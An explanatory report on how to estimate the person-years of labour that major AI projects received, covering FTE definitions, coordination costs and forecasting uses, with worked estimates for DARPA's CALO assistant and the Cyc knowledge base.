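# How many person-years major artificial intelligence projects have received

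## What a person-year measures and why people count them

The largest attempts to build artificial intelligence (AI) have lasted years or even decades, and have involved anywhere from a handful of people to several thousand. The work that went into them is usually measured in person-years, where one person-year is the work of one person employed full time for one year. Two projects with the same total can still be very different, for example in how many people they involved and how long they lasted.

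### The unit

An engineer who joins a project in January and works on nothing else until December contributes one person-year. This report counts a person-year as about 1,800 hours, which is a little high. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* describes a year of research work as roughly 35 hours a week with four to six weeks of holiday, or between 1,610 and 1,680 hours. The same logged hours would therefore make 7 to 12 per cent more person-years under the Finnish definition, a difference smaller than most other uncertainties in this subject.

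Many people give a project only part of their time, and the full-time equivalent (FTE) corrects for this. A professor who spends one day a week on a project counts as one person but 0.2 FTE. The OECD's *Main Definitions and Conventions for the Measurement of Research and Experimental Development* (1994), a summary of the rules by which governments count research staff, explains that counting only dedicated research staff understates the effort, while counting everyone who spends some time on research overstates it. The summary treats one FTE as one person-year. Strictly, an FTE is a rate and a person-year is an amount, so 0.2 FTE kept up for five years makes one person-year. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates the FTEs at each organisation doing technical work on AI safety and arrives at a total of 620 across 68 active organisations in 2025. If those staffing levels held all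 year, the field received about 620 person-years in 2025.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a later edition of the same rules, caps each person at one FTE a year, however long the hours. An AI start-up employee who works 3,000 hours in a year therefore counts as one FTE, although those hours would make 1.7 person-years at 1,800 hours each. The manual also counts an accountant who works only for one research team, but not the accounts department that serves the whole firm. Company headcounts seldom show this distinction. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used staff figures for four AI companies from a commercial data source that did not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff.

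The meaning of a person-year total also depends on whether the people worked on a project, a programme or a sustained effort. A project is a group of people building one system or pursuing one design under common direction, such as the team at the AI company DeepMind that built AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go. A programme is a funding scheme that pays for many projects, often at many institutions. One example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts its spending at about $100 million a year. A sustained effort is work on one aim that continues for at least several years with a core of the same people, code or design, such as Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that people began writing by hand in 1984. If a programme funds a new set of groups every three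 years, it can run for ten years without containing a sustained effort. Its labour total then measures the work done in a field, or part of one, and is little guide to how far anyone developed a particular design.

### Equal totals, different efforts

Ten people working for one year and one person working for ten years both supply ten person-years. They would cost about the same in wages but probably wouldn't produce the same result.

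Brooks's classic essay on why software projects run late, *The Mythical Man-Month*, argues that a project's cost varies with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without having to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. Programmers have to talk to each other, and each newcomer needs training, which takes time from someone who already knows the work. If every part of the job must be coordinated with every other part, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, or 45 pairs for ten people. Some steps, especially debugging, also have to wait for others, and adding staff does not shorten the wait.

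Economists express the same idea as one number. In Whitfill and Wu's model of AI research, the yearly improvement in algorithms depends on research effort raised to a power λ, where λ is at most 1. When λ is 1, doubling effort doubles yearly progress. When λ is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles progress, because people working at the same time partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work. If, for illustration, labour is the only input, earlier progress makes later progress neither easier nor harder, and λ is 0.5, three ways of spending ten person-years compare as follows.

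| Effort | Total (person-years) | Duration | Peak team | Pairs at peak | Progress at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people for one year | 10 | 1 year | 10 | 45 | 3.2 |
| Teams of 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 in successive years | 10 | 5 years | 4 | 6 | 6.8 |
| One person for ten years | 10 | 10 years | 1 | 0 | 10 |

This calculation overstates how well a lone worker would do, because it ignores the value of mixed skills, and some systems need more kinds of expertise than one person has. Ten years is also long enough for advances in computers and the rest of the field to make a design obsolete, which Brooks names as the one risk of using fewer people for longer. The total is the same in every row, so the differences in the last column come entirely from team size and duration. Each case therefore needs at least the total, the duration and the peak team size, because the total alone cannot distinguish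 a small group that worked on one design for decades from a large one that dispersed after eighteen months.

### What people use the totals for

Forecasters can use person-years to distinguish a year in which fifty people worked on AI from a year in which fifty thousand did. Arguments from calendar time ("the field has been trying since 1956") are common, but they count those years equally. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) calculates how much the choice of measure affects a forecast. It estimates the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human, by the end of 2036. The method uses no information about how AI works. It treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success, and lowers the estimate of that chance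 for every trial that has failed so far.

Davidson first counted each calendar year from 1956 as one trial, gave the first trial a 1 in 300 chance of success, and got a forecast of 4 per cent. He then redefined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in all the researcher-years the field had ever received. Under that definition, a trial takes ten more person-years when the field has had 1,000 and a thousand more when it has had 100,000, which builds in diminishing returns. A faster-growing field also gets through more trials each year. If cumulative labour grows by 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth in US research staff that he used as his benchmark, there are about four trials a year, and if it grows by 11 per cent, his central figure for AI, there are between ten and eleven. He set the chance per trial so that the two definitions would agree at the benchmark rate. At 11 per cent growth, the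 forecast doubled to 8 per cent.

Davidson's forecast, now only of historical interest, was weakened by poor data on how fast the number of AI researchers was growing. He found no source that reported this growth directly, so he based his figure of 11 per cent mainly on a count of published papers. His other sources implied growth of anywhere from 3 to 21 per cent, which would put the forecast anywhere from 3.2 to 11 per cent. Better labour figures would have narrowed that range considerably.

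Ideally the forecaster would also know how good the researchers were. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) proposed quality-adjusted researcher years as an input to forecasts, alongside funding and computing power. This measure weights each person-year by the researcher's productivity. If person *i* gives *t*ᵢ person-years and is *q*ᵢ times as productive as a reference researcher, the adjusted total is the sum of *q*ᵢ*t*ᵢ. For example, a team of five that works for two years, with one member three times as productive as the reference and four equal to it, supplies 10 person-years and 14 adjusted ones. Ten beginners at half the reference level, working for one year, also supply 10 person-years, but only 5 adjusted ones.

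Weighting person-years by productivity is difficult because pay, seniority and citations are all rough proxies, and each reflects much besides productivity. Inferring productivity from results would be circular, because the approach that succeeded would always appear to have had the better researchers. Nobody could then use the adjusted total to tell whether the approach or the people made the difference. Whitfill and Wu make no adjustment and list that among the limitations of their study. For most projects, the evidence probably supports only a plain total with a note on who the staff were, such as students or experienced engineers.

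People also use effort figures to judge whether an approach had a fair trial. niplav (2025), an entrant in an estimation contest, considers what the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might show. It directly supports the conclusion that deep learning is enough to produce very capable machines. Support for the further conclusion that deep learning is necessary, with no cleverer method waiting to be found, has to come from the failure of the alternatives, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people tried them. niplav writes this unknown amount of effort as "??? person-years" and sets out to estimate it.

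Even when the number of person-years is known, it doesn't show whether a method could work. A method may receive thousands of person-years and fail because a necessary idea or a fast enough computer did not yet exist, in which case more labour of the same kind would have changed little. If the work was spread over a hundred abandoned prototypes, each was tested only lightly. A small total is easier to interpret, since it at least rules out that people tried the approach at length.

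Planners count person-years for a more practical reason, to estimate what a new project will need. Levin and Maas ask when a government could speed up the arrival of AGI with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Their answer depends on what they call the surface area of a problem, meaning how readily it divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could yet have listed the sub-problems. By 1942 people could list them, so additional money and staff sped up the work. Brooks's point about divisible tasks therefore also applies to a national programme.

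The precedents that Levin and Maas collect differ in both duration and cost. They put the Manhattan Project at about three and a half years and the Apollo moon programme at eight at most, and each took about 0.4 per cent of US national income at its peak. The Human Genome Project ran for 13 years at the equivalent of $400 million a year, and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO took 19 years to develop at under $33 million a year. These costs include materials and equipment as well as labour, so anyone planning to hire people needs a separate measure of the labour.

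### Hand-written rules and trained networks

People have used person-years to plan AI work since the field began. In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) estimated the labour needed to program a computer to pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. That is 3,000 person-years, or about 4,400 if they worked 225 eight-hour days a year instead of the 330 or so that his arithmetic implies. Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed a "child machine", a much simpler program that would acquire most of its abilities by being taught.

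Symbolic AI stays close to the method Turing hoped to avoid. People write facts and rules in a formal notation, and a general program, the inference engine, combines them to reach conclusions. Turing describes something similar as one possible design for the child machine, with a built-in system of logic. If the machine has stored the statements that everything the teacher says is true and that the teacher has said to do the homework, it derives the instruction to do its homework and starts. The approach is attractive because a person can read and correct each step, but somebody has to supply the statements, their exceptions and advice about which rule to try first. A larger body of knowledge takes more writing and more checking against existing statements, so labour is the main input, and a person-year total is a fairly direct measure of how much the builders put in. Cyc is the best-known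 case.

A neural network is a large set of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The weights start out more or less random, so the network has almost no content at first. In training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over enormous numbers of examples. Nobody writes the resulting knowledge down or can simply read it off the weights afterwards. People design the network, gather and clean the data, keep the machines running and, for much of their time, try out variations to see which work better. These experiments also use a great deal of computing power. *Epoch impact report 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, says developers need computing power for the experiments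 behind further progress as well as for large training runs. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes the amount needed to keep up the present pace as growing exponentially.

For trained networks, a person-year total measures labour but leaves out the other large input, computing power. Whitfill and Wu model research effort as a joint product of the two. Two laboratories with equal staffs can make very unequal efforts if one has ten times the machines. The total also depends on whose work is counted. The network would have learned nothing without the people who wrote the books and web pages in its training data, but they were not working on the project, so a count of its staff leaves them out. In a symbolic system, the project's own employees do the equivalent work of putting knowledge into a form the machine can use, so the total includes all of it.

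## How to estimate a project's person-years

Few AI projects publish a person-year total, so an estimator usually has to calculate one from other figures. The estimator decides whose labour counts, collects evidence about people, money and dates, calculates the total by at least two methods, works out why the results differ, and reports a range with a grade for the evidence. The decision about whose labour counts has to come first, because an estimator who leaves it until the end can pick whichever definition makes two conflicting figures agree.

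### The boundary and the evidence

The project boundary sets whose work, and from which years, to count in the total. CALO (the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), a program meant to do the work of an office assistant, could have several boundaries. *Software That Learns from Users* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) describes how CALO used patterns in a person's e-mail to learn which colleagues and projects mattered, turned meeting transcripts into to-do lists, and learned routine tasks, such as buying books online, from a user who taught it. On 16 July 2003, DARPA announced a contract for SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, to lead the work for five years with 20 other institutions (DARPA, 2003).

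The money came from a DARPA programme called PAL (Personalized Assistant that Learns), which also paid Carnegie Mellon University to build a separate assistant, RADAR. *SKIPAL Phase 2 Final Technical Report* (Deans, Keifer and colleagues, 2009) describes another team that was preparing PAL software for military use by August 2007. According to *Artificial intelligence*, SRI's short history of CALO, SRI spun out a company called Siri in 2007, which Apple bought in 2010 for its voice assistant.

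A count could therefore cover only CALO, all of PAL, or everything up to the sale of Siri. The best boundary for CALO as a project, rather than a programme, is the work that SRI and its partners did on the office assistant in the five years from July 2003. This boundary excludes RADAR and Siri. It also excludes the earlier research that CALO built on, if inherited work counts only when the same group did it towards the same aim. The military work is harder to separate because it began while CALO was still running and drew on the same programme.

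SRI had 20 partners, so its own staff list would be a poor guide to the project's total person-years. The OECD manual on research statistics separates internal personnel, whom an organisation employs, from external personnel, who contribute from outside, and a project total has to include both.

The estimator then has to find out what each figure counts. A headcount may be a plan, a peak, a yearly average or the number of people who ever took part. A budget may be only a request. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2006) lists $63.0 million in planned spending for the 2007 fiscal year on the budget line that contained PAL. Congress then reduced the funds, and the 2008 edition lists $39.2 million for PAL in the 2007 fiscal year. If each worker cost $200,000 a year, an estimate based on the request would be nearly 120 person-years too high for that year.

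### Four routes to a total

The quickest way to estimate a project's person-years is to use a total from someone who worked on it. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, gives a total of roughly 100 person-years for the product of Scalyr, a software company its author founded in 2011. The product finds faults in web applications by searching their logs. The same author and two friends spent about four months on the first version of the program that became Google Docs, or about one person-year. Scalyr is a useful comparison for AI projects because its product was a substantial commercial one but not extraordinary.

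The accuracy of a reported total depends on how well the reporter knows the staffing, and readers often cannot tell what the total includes. Scalyr's seems to cover engineers but not sales or office staff. It can be roughly checked because the team grew to "dozens of engineers" over ten years. If the team grew steadily from two people to 24, the average was 13 and the total was 130 person-years, reasonably close to the reported 100. Multiplying the final team size by ten years would have given 240.

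The headcount route avoids that mistake by treating each year separately:

*E* = Σ *N*(*t*) × *f*(*t*)

A project's total in person-years, *E*, is the sum of *N*(*t*) × *f*(*t*) over all its years, where *N*(*t*) is the average number of people on the project in year *t* and *f*(*t*) is the average share of their working time they gave to it. Each year's product is the project's full-time equivalent (FTE) for that year. For example, a project with 10 people at half time in its first year, 20 at 80 per cent in its second and 12 at half time in its third received 5 + 16 + 6 = 27 person-years. Adding up the headcounts alone would give 42.

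This route needs a staffing history and an idea of how people divided their time. Organisations often publish a headcount but seldom publish *f*, and surveys may not reveal it either. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, distinguishes surveys of employers, who report how much time staff devote to research, from surveys of individuals, which record only each person's main activity. Someone who spends 40 per cent of the week on research, and less on any other single activity, appears in the second kind of survey as a researcher, with no record that the other 60 per cent went elsewhere.

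Where staffing is unknown but spending is public, the estimator can divide the money by the cost of a worker:

*E* = *B* / *c*

Here *c* is the loaded cost, the yearly cost of one worker including salary, benefits, overheads and equipment, and *B* is the labour budget, which must cover the same expenses. Dividing a whole research budget by a salary is an easy mistake, and it gives far too many person-years because part of the budget paid for offices, equipment and benefits.

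NSF's *Research and Development in Industry* (2008) has a workable definition of *c*. It divides everything a company spends on research and development (R&D), including pay, materials and equipment depreciation, by the full-time equivalent number of R&D scientists and engineers. The spending includes the pay of all R&D personnel, but the divisor counts only scientists and engineers. An estimate that uses this *c* therefore gives the person-years of scientists and engineers, excluding those of any technicians.

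Loaded cost varies between industries. For 2001, NSF's *R&D funds per full-time equivalent (FTE) R&D scientist or engineer* gives $189,000 across all industries, $160,000 in software and $244,000 in companies whose business is scientific research. NSF's spending and staff figures for 2004 imply about $187,000 across all industries, $155,000 in computer systems design and $254,000 in scientific research. For American computing research in the mid-2000s, a sensible central value is $200,000, within a range of $150,000 to $250,000. Other countries and decades need their own figures because pay and what a researcher achieves in a year both differ widely.

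An estimate based on a project's budget will be too high if much of the money did not pay for labour. The estimator should subtract the contractor's profit, which is usually a small part of the budget, and any large computer purchase, which can be most of it. If the lead contractor pays its partners through subcontracts, adding their budgets to its own counts the partners' share twice. NSF excludes contracted-out research from each company's spending for this reason.

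The remaining method is to take a list of authors or contributors and add up the time each person spent on the project. SKIPAL, one of the military adaptations of PAL software, ran its second phase from February 2008 to May 2009, and its final report has eleven authors from SRI, a US Navy research centre and the defence company Northrop Grumman. Eleven people working for those sixteen months would supply 14.7 person-years at full time, or 7.3 at half time. The true figure could lie outside that range, because a list can include a manager who worked for a few days and omit a programmer who worked for a year. Author lists are most useful when the paper also states what each person did. When a project has published several papers, the estimator has to count each person only once.

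A fifth route works backwards from the size of the output, usually lines of code, and is mainly of use for open-source software.

### Reconciling the answers

Two routes rarely give the same total. If they differ by more than a factor of two, the usual causes are worth checking in turn: whether both figures cover the same organisations and years, whether the headcount is a peak or a cumulative number, whether the cost is a salary, and whether people worked part time. The estimator can also set the two routes equal and solve for the input with the least evidence behind it, which is usually the time share. For a project with *N* participants over *T* years,

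*f* = *B* / (*c* × *N* × *T*)

A result above 1 means that another input is wrong, since nobody can give a project more than all of their working time. A result of 0.05 suggests that *N* includes many people who hardly took part. This is a good way to find errors, but once the estimator has chosen *f* to make the routes agree, their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

Because these formulas multiply and divide, it is easiest to express uncertainty as a factor. If the true value of one input could be higher or lower by a factor *F*₁ and that of another by *F*₂, and the two errors are independent, the factor *F* for the total follows from

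ln *F* = √[(ln *F*₁)² + (ln *F*₂)²]

Most of the uncertainty in an estimate comes from its least certain input. If the budget is known to within a factor of 1.05 and the loaded cost per person-year to within a factor of 1.3, the total is uncertain by a factor of 1.31, so a more exact budget would make almost no difference. If the headcount is known to within a factor of 1.5 and the share of time participants spent on the project only to within a factor of 2, the total is uncertain by a factor of 2.2. A documented budget is therefore often better evidence of labour than a documented number of participants, even though the number of participants seems more closely related to person-years.

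Each estimate also needs one of three evidence grades, because a range does not show how much of the estimate rests on documents and how much on judgement.

| Evidence grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Cross-checked | Two routes, with evidence from different origins, give totals within a factor of two, and nobody adjusted an input to make them agree |
| From a single source | One source reports the total, or the staffing and time shares needed to calculate it, and no independent route confirms it |
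| Inferred | No source reports the labour, and the estimator had to supply at least one essential input, such as the time share or the loaded cost |

Ten articles that repeat one press release count as one source. A headcount and a cost also count as one source if the company calculated the cost from the headcount. The grade describes the evidence, not the width of the range, so an inferred estimate can have a narrower range than a cross-checked one if the missing input could not have varied much.

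### CALO in person-years

SRI gives a figure of $150 million over five years, but it could be for either CALO or PAL as a whole. DARPA's *Contracts between $100M-$200M* removes most of the doubt. It lists $156.4 million that the agency committed to SRI for PAL between 2000 and 2015, under a contract that also paid SRI's partners. This sum may include some of the cost of the military adaptation and part of the cost of RADAR. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes SRI as the prime contractor for both CALO and RADAR, although DARPA's original announcement lists a separate award to Carnegie Mellon.

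The estimate for CALO depends more on the loaded cost of a person-year than on which budget figure is correct. At $200,000 per person-year, $150 million pays for 750 person-years and $156.4 million for 782. But $150 million pays for only 600 person-years at $250,000, a typical loaded cost for a research company, and for 1,000 at $150,000. SRI's own costs were probably towards the upper end, but graduate students at the partner universities would have cost less, which lowers the average.

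The number of people who worked on CALO is less certain than the money. SRI's short history and its *75 Years of Innovation* both give more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. HuffPost, in a long article on the origins of Siri, calls CALO a 500-person effort with 27 teams. Adam Cheyer of SRI told the business magazine Red Herring (2006) of a plan to bring together about 150 leading experts. MIT Technology Review and UCLA Alumni's *Adam Cheyer, M.S. '93* give 25 institutions, but the number of institutions doesn't affect the calculation. Five years of full-time work would come to 750 person-years for 150 people, 1,500 for 300 and 2,500 for 500.

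SRI's figure of 300 people therefore gives 1,500 person-years, twice the central estimate from the budget. At that total, the budget would have come to $100,000 per person-year, about half the usual loaded cost, and at 2,500 person-years it would have come to $60,000, less than half the lowest industry average above. The most likely explanation is that most participants worked on CALO for only part of their time, or for only some of the five years. Solving for the time share with 300 people gives *f* = 150,000,000 / (200,000 × 300 × 5), or 0.5.

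There is some direct evidence that CALO researchers worked part-time. Cheyer, its chief architect, split his time between CALO and another SRI programme, which advised companies such as Motorola on smartphones, according to HuffPost. Pedro Domingos, who worked on combining logic with probability for CALO, was an associate professor at the University of Washington and presumably had students to teach. The figure of 300 may also include everyone who passed through. A student who worked full time for two years and then left counts as one researcher but supplied two person-years, not five. The implied share of 0.5 reflects both part-time work and turnover, and no published source separates them.

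Overheads account for the rest of the confusion. If the average salary was $100,000, dividing the budget by salary instead of loaded cost would give 1,500 person-years, the same as 300 full-time researchers would have supplied. The two estimates would match, although the first leaves out overheads and the second counts part-time researchers as full-time. Profit has a much smaller effect. In a contract between DARPA and SRI for a language project called Nightingale, the fee was $0.8 million out of $13.9 million, just under 6 per cent. A similar fee on CALO would lower the central estimate from 750 to about 710 person-years.

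| Route | Calculation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Money, central loaded cost | $150 million ÷ $200,000 | 750 |
| Money, loaded cost halved | $150 million ÷ $100,000 | 1,500 |
| People, all full time | 300 × 5 × 1 | 1,500 |
| People, time share halved | 300 × 5 × 0.5 | 750 |
| People, time share halved again | 300 × 5 × 0.25 | 375 |

Halving the loaded cost doubles the estimate, and halving the time share halves it. The loaded cost is easier to pin down because NSF's surveys show what comparable employers spent, whereas a time share of 0.3 or 0.8 would be equally believable for a university researcher. The budget-based estimate should therefore set the range. Its match with the number in Cheyer's plan is weak evidence that it is right. A budget of $30 million a year would pay for 150 full-time workers at $200,000 each, the same number as in the plan, but Cheyer was describing what was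 planned and referring to leading experts, which probably left out many of the students and programmers.

Counting all of PAL instead of only CALO would have changed the answer more than any of these corrections except the halved loaded cost. The budget line that contained PAL received $47.8 million in the 2005 fiscal year and, according to the 2007 edition of DARPA's budget sheet, $49.5 million in 2006. PAL itself received $39.2 million in 2007 and $34.1 million in 2008. Funding continued after CALO's five years. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) shows $27.3 million for 2009 and estimates of $26.3 million and $16.3 million for the following two years. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2011) records the programme's completion. Those seven years add up to $240 million, or about 1,200 person-years at $200,000 each, excluding the first funding from 2003 and 2004. Using the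 programme's budget for the project would overstate CALO by at least 60 per cent.

CALO therefore received between 600 and 1,000 person-years over five years, most likely about 750, or an average of 120 to 200 full-time equivalents. More than 300 people took part, but no source gives the size of the team at its peak. The evidence for this estimate is graded as inferred. Two independent sources support the budget, but no source reports the labour, and the loaded cost is an average from other employers. The headcount is not an independent check, because the share of time people spent on the project was calculated from the budget. Even the low estimate is six times the labour that went into Scalyr, which took twice as long.

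## Cyc: checking a reported total of 2,000 person-years

Doug Lenat, the computer scientist who started Cyc in 1984 and led it until he died in August 2023, put the effort at 2,000 person-years. That is more than two and a half times the central estimate for CALO, which has to be worked out from its budget, and it covers almost eight times as many years. Lenat's total is plausible but probably too high. How much too high depends mainly on whether one counts the work Cyc's staff did for paying customers.

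### What the staff wrote

Cyc is a store of common-sense knowledge that people write by hand in formal logic. Most of its statements are too obvious for anyone to put in a book. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

Cyc's staff wrote down general knowledge because the expert systems of the early 1980s lacked it. These programs applied a specialist's rules to a narrow field and failed when a question fell outside it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed this failure on the missing general knowledge. They thought the same lack stopped programs from learning, since people learn something new by comparing it with what they already know. They expected that if staff wrote enough by hand, the machine would eventually be able to learn the rest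 by reading. Lenat called this priming the pump.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small example of how Cyc reasons. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description doesn't mention a smile, so the program needs six more statements:

- people love their children
- a daughter is one of a person's children
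- a first step is a significant accomplishment
- people are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something
- happy people smile
- anyone who sees an event knows who did what

The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the statements two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after several steps, so the assumption must be wrong. Because each statement is true only by default (some parents don't love their children), the result is a strong argument but not a proof.

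Staff found statements to add by reading random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if a sentence says that a horse went into a barn while "its head" was still wet, readers know that the head is the horse's. A staff member would write that horses have heads and barns don't, then generalize the first statement to animals. The same person would add that an animal has only one head, keeps the same one for life, doesn't share it with another animal, and so on. Staff checked each statement by hand for accuracy, generality, and the contexts in which it holds.

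### Forecasts and reported totals

At a meeting in 1983, Lenat and other AI researchers estimated that writing down common sense would take between 1,000 and 3,000 person-years. The 1985 plan estimated about 150 person-years for a much smaller task, encoding a one-volume desk encyclopedia. It had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and the estimate assumed that each person would encode one paragraph a day, 200 days a year. At the same rate, the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, with nine times as many articles at about five times the length, would have taken about 6,750 person-years.

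Liu's (2025) long history of the project, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, treats the 150 person-years as the total work for the plan's first two phases. In the plan, the figure covers only the people entering the data. It leaves out the researchers, who meant to write the first 1 per cent of the articles and the first half of the common-sense knowledge themselves, much more slowly. It also leaves out the work of designing the logical language and the editing tools.

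In autumn 1985, each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The plan depended on Lenat and colleagues' guess that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand. According to Liu, the team instead decided to write mainly what the encyclopedia left out. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time of WIRED's 1994 interview *CYC-O*, the target had risen from 1 million rules to 2 million and then 4 million, because the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are". Another 20 to 40 million pieces of common knowledge were to follow over the next decade.

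A year later, Lenat gave the first report of labour already spent, writing that "a person-century of effort" had gone into Cyc since 1984. Later accounts put the total at well over 1,000 person-years, and then at 2,000. Liu, who collected every figure released by Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, also arrives at 2,000 person-years, and gives totals of 30 million entries and $200 million in costs.

| Year | Person-years | What the figure covers |
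|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1,000–3,000 | Forecast for the whole task |
| 1985 | 150 | Forecast for staff encoding a desk encyclopedia |
| 1986 | 350 | Forecast for 250,000 rules |
| 1995 | 100 | Reported effort since 1984 |
| 2023 | 2,000 | Reported effort over four decades |

If the last figure is right, the earliest of the three forecasts was the most accurate, although it was meant for a finished system.

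### Checking the total against the staff

Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a four-decade project of 50 people, so the reported total of 2,000 person-years may simply be 40 times 50. If so, it overstates the work done in the early years. Lenat began in 1984 with one colleague, Mary Shepherd, and the person-century of work done by 1995 averages only about nine full-time workers over the first eleven years.

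Headcounts for particular years are hard to find. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) lists 54 employees besides Lenat in March 2005. About a decade earlier, the project had left MCC, the industry research consortium that first paid for it, and become a company. Built In's *Cycorp*, an undated entry on a jobs site, lists 50 employees. ZoomInfo's *Cycorp*, an entry in a business directory, lists between 51 and 200, and Liu found the same range in Lenat's later statements.

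If the person-century runs to the end of 1995 and the staff averaged 55 from then on, the total is 1,310 person-years by the end of 2017 and 1,585 by the end of 2022, which is about a fifth short of 2,000. Either the later staff was larger or the person-century figure was too low.

| Person-years to the end of 1995 | Average staff, 1996–2022 | Total by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1,450 |
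| 100 | 55 | 1,585 |
| 100 | 70 | 1,990 |
| 250 | 65 | 2,005 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,800 |

An average of 70 is possible, but Lenat and Marcus put it at 50. They also report that Cycorp tried larger teams and usually got less done in total, because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer. This is the coordination problem Brooks described, and it gave the company a reason to stay small.

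Lenat's figure of 100 person-years is easier to doubt. In 1994 and 1995 he described dozens of people at work on Cyc, and two dozen people working for eleven years would have supplied 264 person-years. The early total could also be higher because the team rewrote Cyc in a more expressive language around 1990, and Liu takes the 100 person-years to cover only the work of entering the knowledge again. However, Lenat counted from 1984, and he was in a position to know.

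The reported cost of $200 million does little to confirm the total of 2,000 person-years, because the two figures may not be independent. Together they imply exactly $100,000 per person-year, and Liu found that this rate hardly changed over the life of the project. Wages rose a good deal over those decades, so the constant rate suggests that someone calculated one figure from the other. The rate is also low. At $150,000 to $200,000 per person-year, the lower half of the range used for CALO, $200 million would pay for only 1,000 to 1,333 person-years.

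Cycorp's website gives two other sums, $100 million in the decade before the company's founding and "hundreds of millions" overall. If the first sum paid for a person-century of work, each person-year would have cost $1 million, which is hard to believe. It also conflicts with Liu's finding that the whole project had cost $60 million by 2002. At $100,000 per person-year, $60 million would pay for 600 person-years, not far from the 485 that the headcount method gives for the end of that year.

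### Whether contract work counts

All of these totals count everyone at Cycorp as working on Cyc, but the company also needed revenue. By 2005 about half of it came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for systems that let a user search several databases with one query. Lenat told MIT Technology Review that "maybe 50 percent" of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. If half the labour did so in every year after 1995, an average staff of 55 would have put only about 840 person-years into the original aim by the end of 2022, including the person-century.

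Excluding all the other contract work would be too strict, because some of it improved Cyc. Cycorp built a system for the Cleveland Clinic that answered doctors' questions about heart surgery. Liu cites a 2019 talk in which Lenat said the project had added 120,000 entries, and that 95 per cent of the entries Cyc used to answer the questions were already there. The staff were therefore extending and testing the same body of knowledge. Some contract work was less useful to Cyc. Liu quotes anonymous former employees who describe programmers hand-coding algorithms to get a customer's project working before a deadline, though Liu treats these accounts as unverified. Cycorp's recruitment page also lists office support staff and engineers who maintain systems for clients.

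A count of the work on Cyc should include work on its knowledge, language and reasoning programs, whoever paid for it, and exclude work that only one customer could use. No source separates the two kinds of work, so the best available answer is two estimates. Cycorp and the MCC team before it probably supplied between 1,400 and 2,000 person-years by the end of 2022, most likely about 1,600. Of these, probably between 800 and 1,050 advanced Cyc's original aim.

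The evidence for the larger total is graded as single-source because nearly every figure, including the headcounts, comes from Lenat or his company. The smaller total is graded as inferred because it applies a remark about funding in 2005 to 27 years of labour. The effort had lasted about 38 years, with a peak team of at least 55 people and perhaps as many as 200.

### Checking the total against the output

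Judging by another of Lenat's figures, which Liu also reports, 2,000 person-years seems far too low. Around 1990 the team found that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to work it out, debug it and test it. At that rate, 30 million entries would take 40 million hours, or about 22,000 person-years, eleven times the reported total. Two thousand person-years is 3.6 million hours, which agrees with the "few million person-hours" that Lenat and Marcus mention but allows only about seven minutes per entry.

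Entries may have taken less time to produce as Cyc grew, but that can explain only part of the gap, because the gap already existed in 1995. By then, 100 person-years, or 180,000 hours, had produced about a million entries, or one every 11 minutes.

One idea often produced several entries. The horse's wet head led to a general statement that animals have heads, and then to half a dozen more about the number, position and size of those heads. If 80 minutes covered a group of seven, each entry would take about 11 minutes. Nobody has published the size of a typical group, so the match with the 1995 figure may be luck, but such groups would explain much of the gap.

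Simple facts are also far quicker to enter than rules. Between 2004 and 2008, Cycorp ran a database on terrorism with more than 200,000 entries, such as the year a group was founded. According to Liu, an intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 of these an hour. At that rate, 200,000 entries would take 2,000 hours, or just over one person-year, compared with 148 person-years at 80 minutes each.

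A mixture of rules and facts could easily fit the reported total. If each rule took 80 minutes and each fact 36 seconds, 2,000 person-years would be enough for about 2.5 million rules and 27.5 million facts. But Lenat and Marcus say almost all of Cyc's entries are general rules of thumb, because Cyc can look up most facts elsewhere. If they are right, simple facts do little to explain the total, and the typical time per rule must have fallen below 80 minutes quite early.

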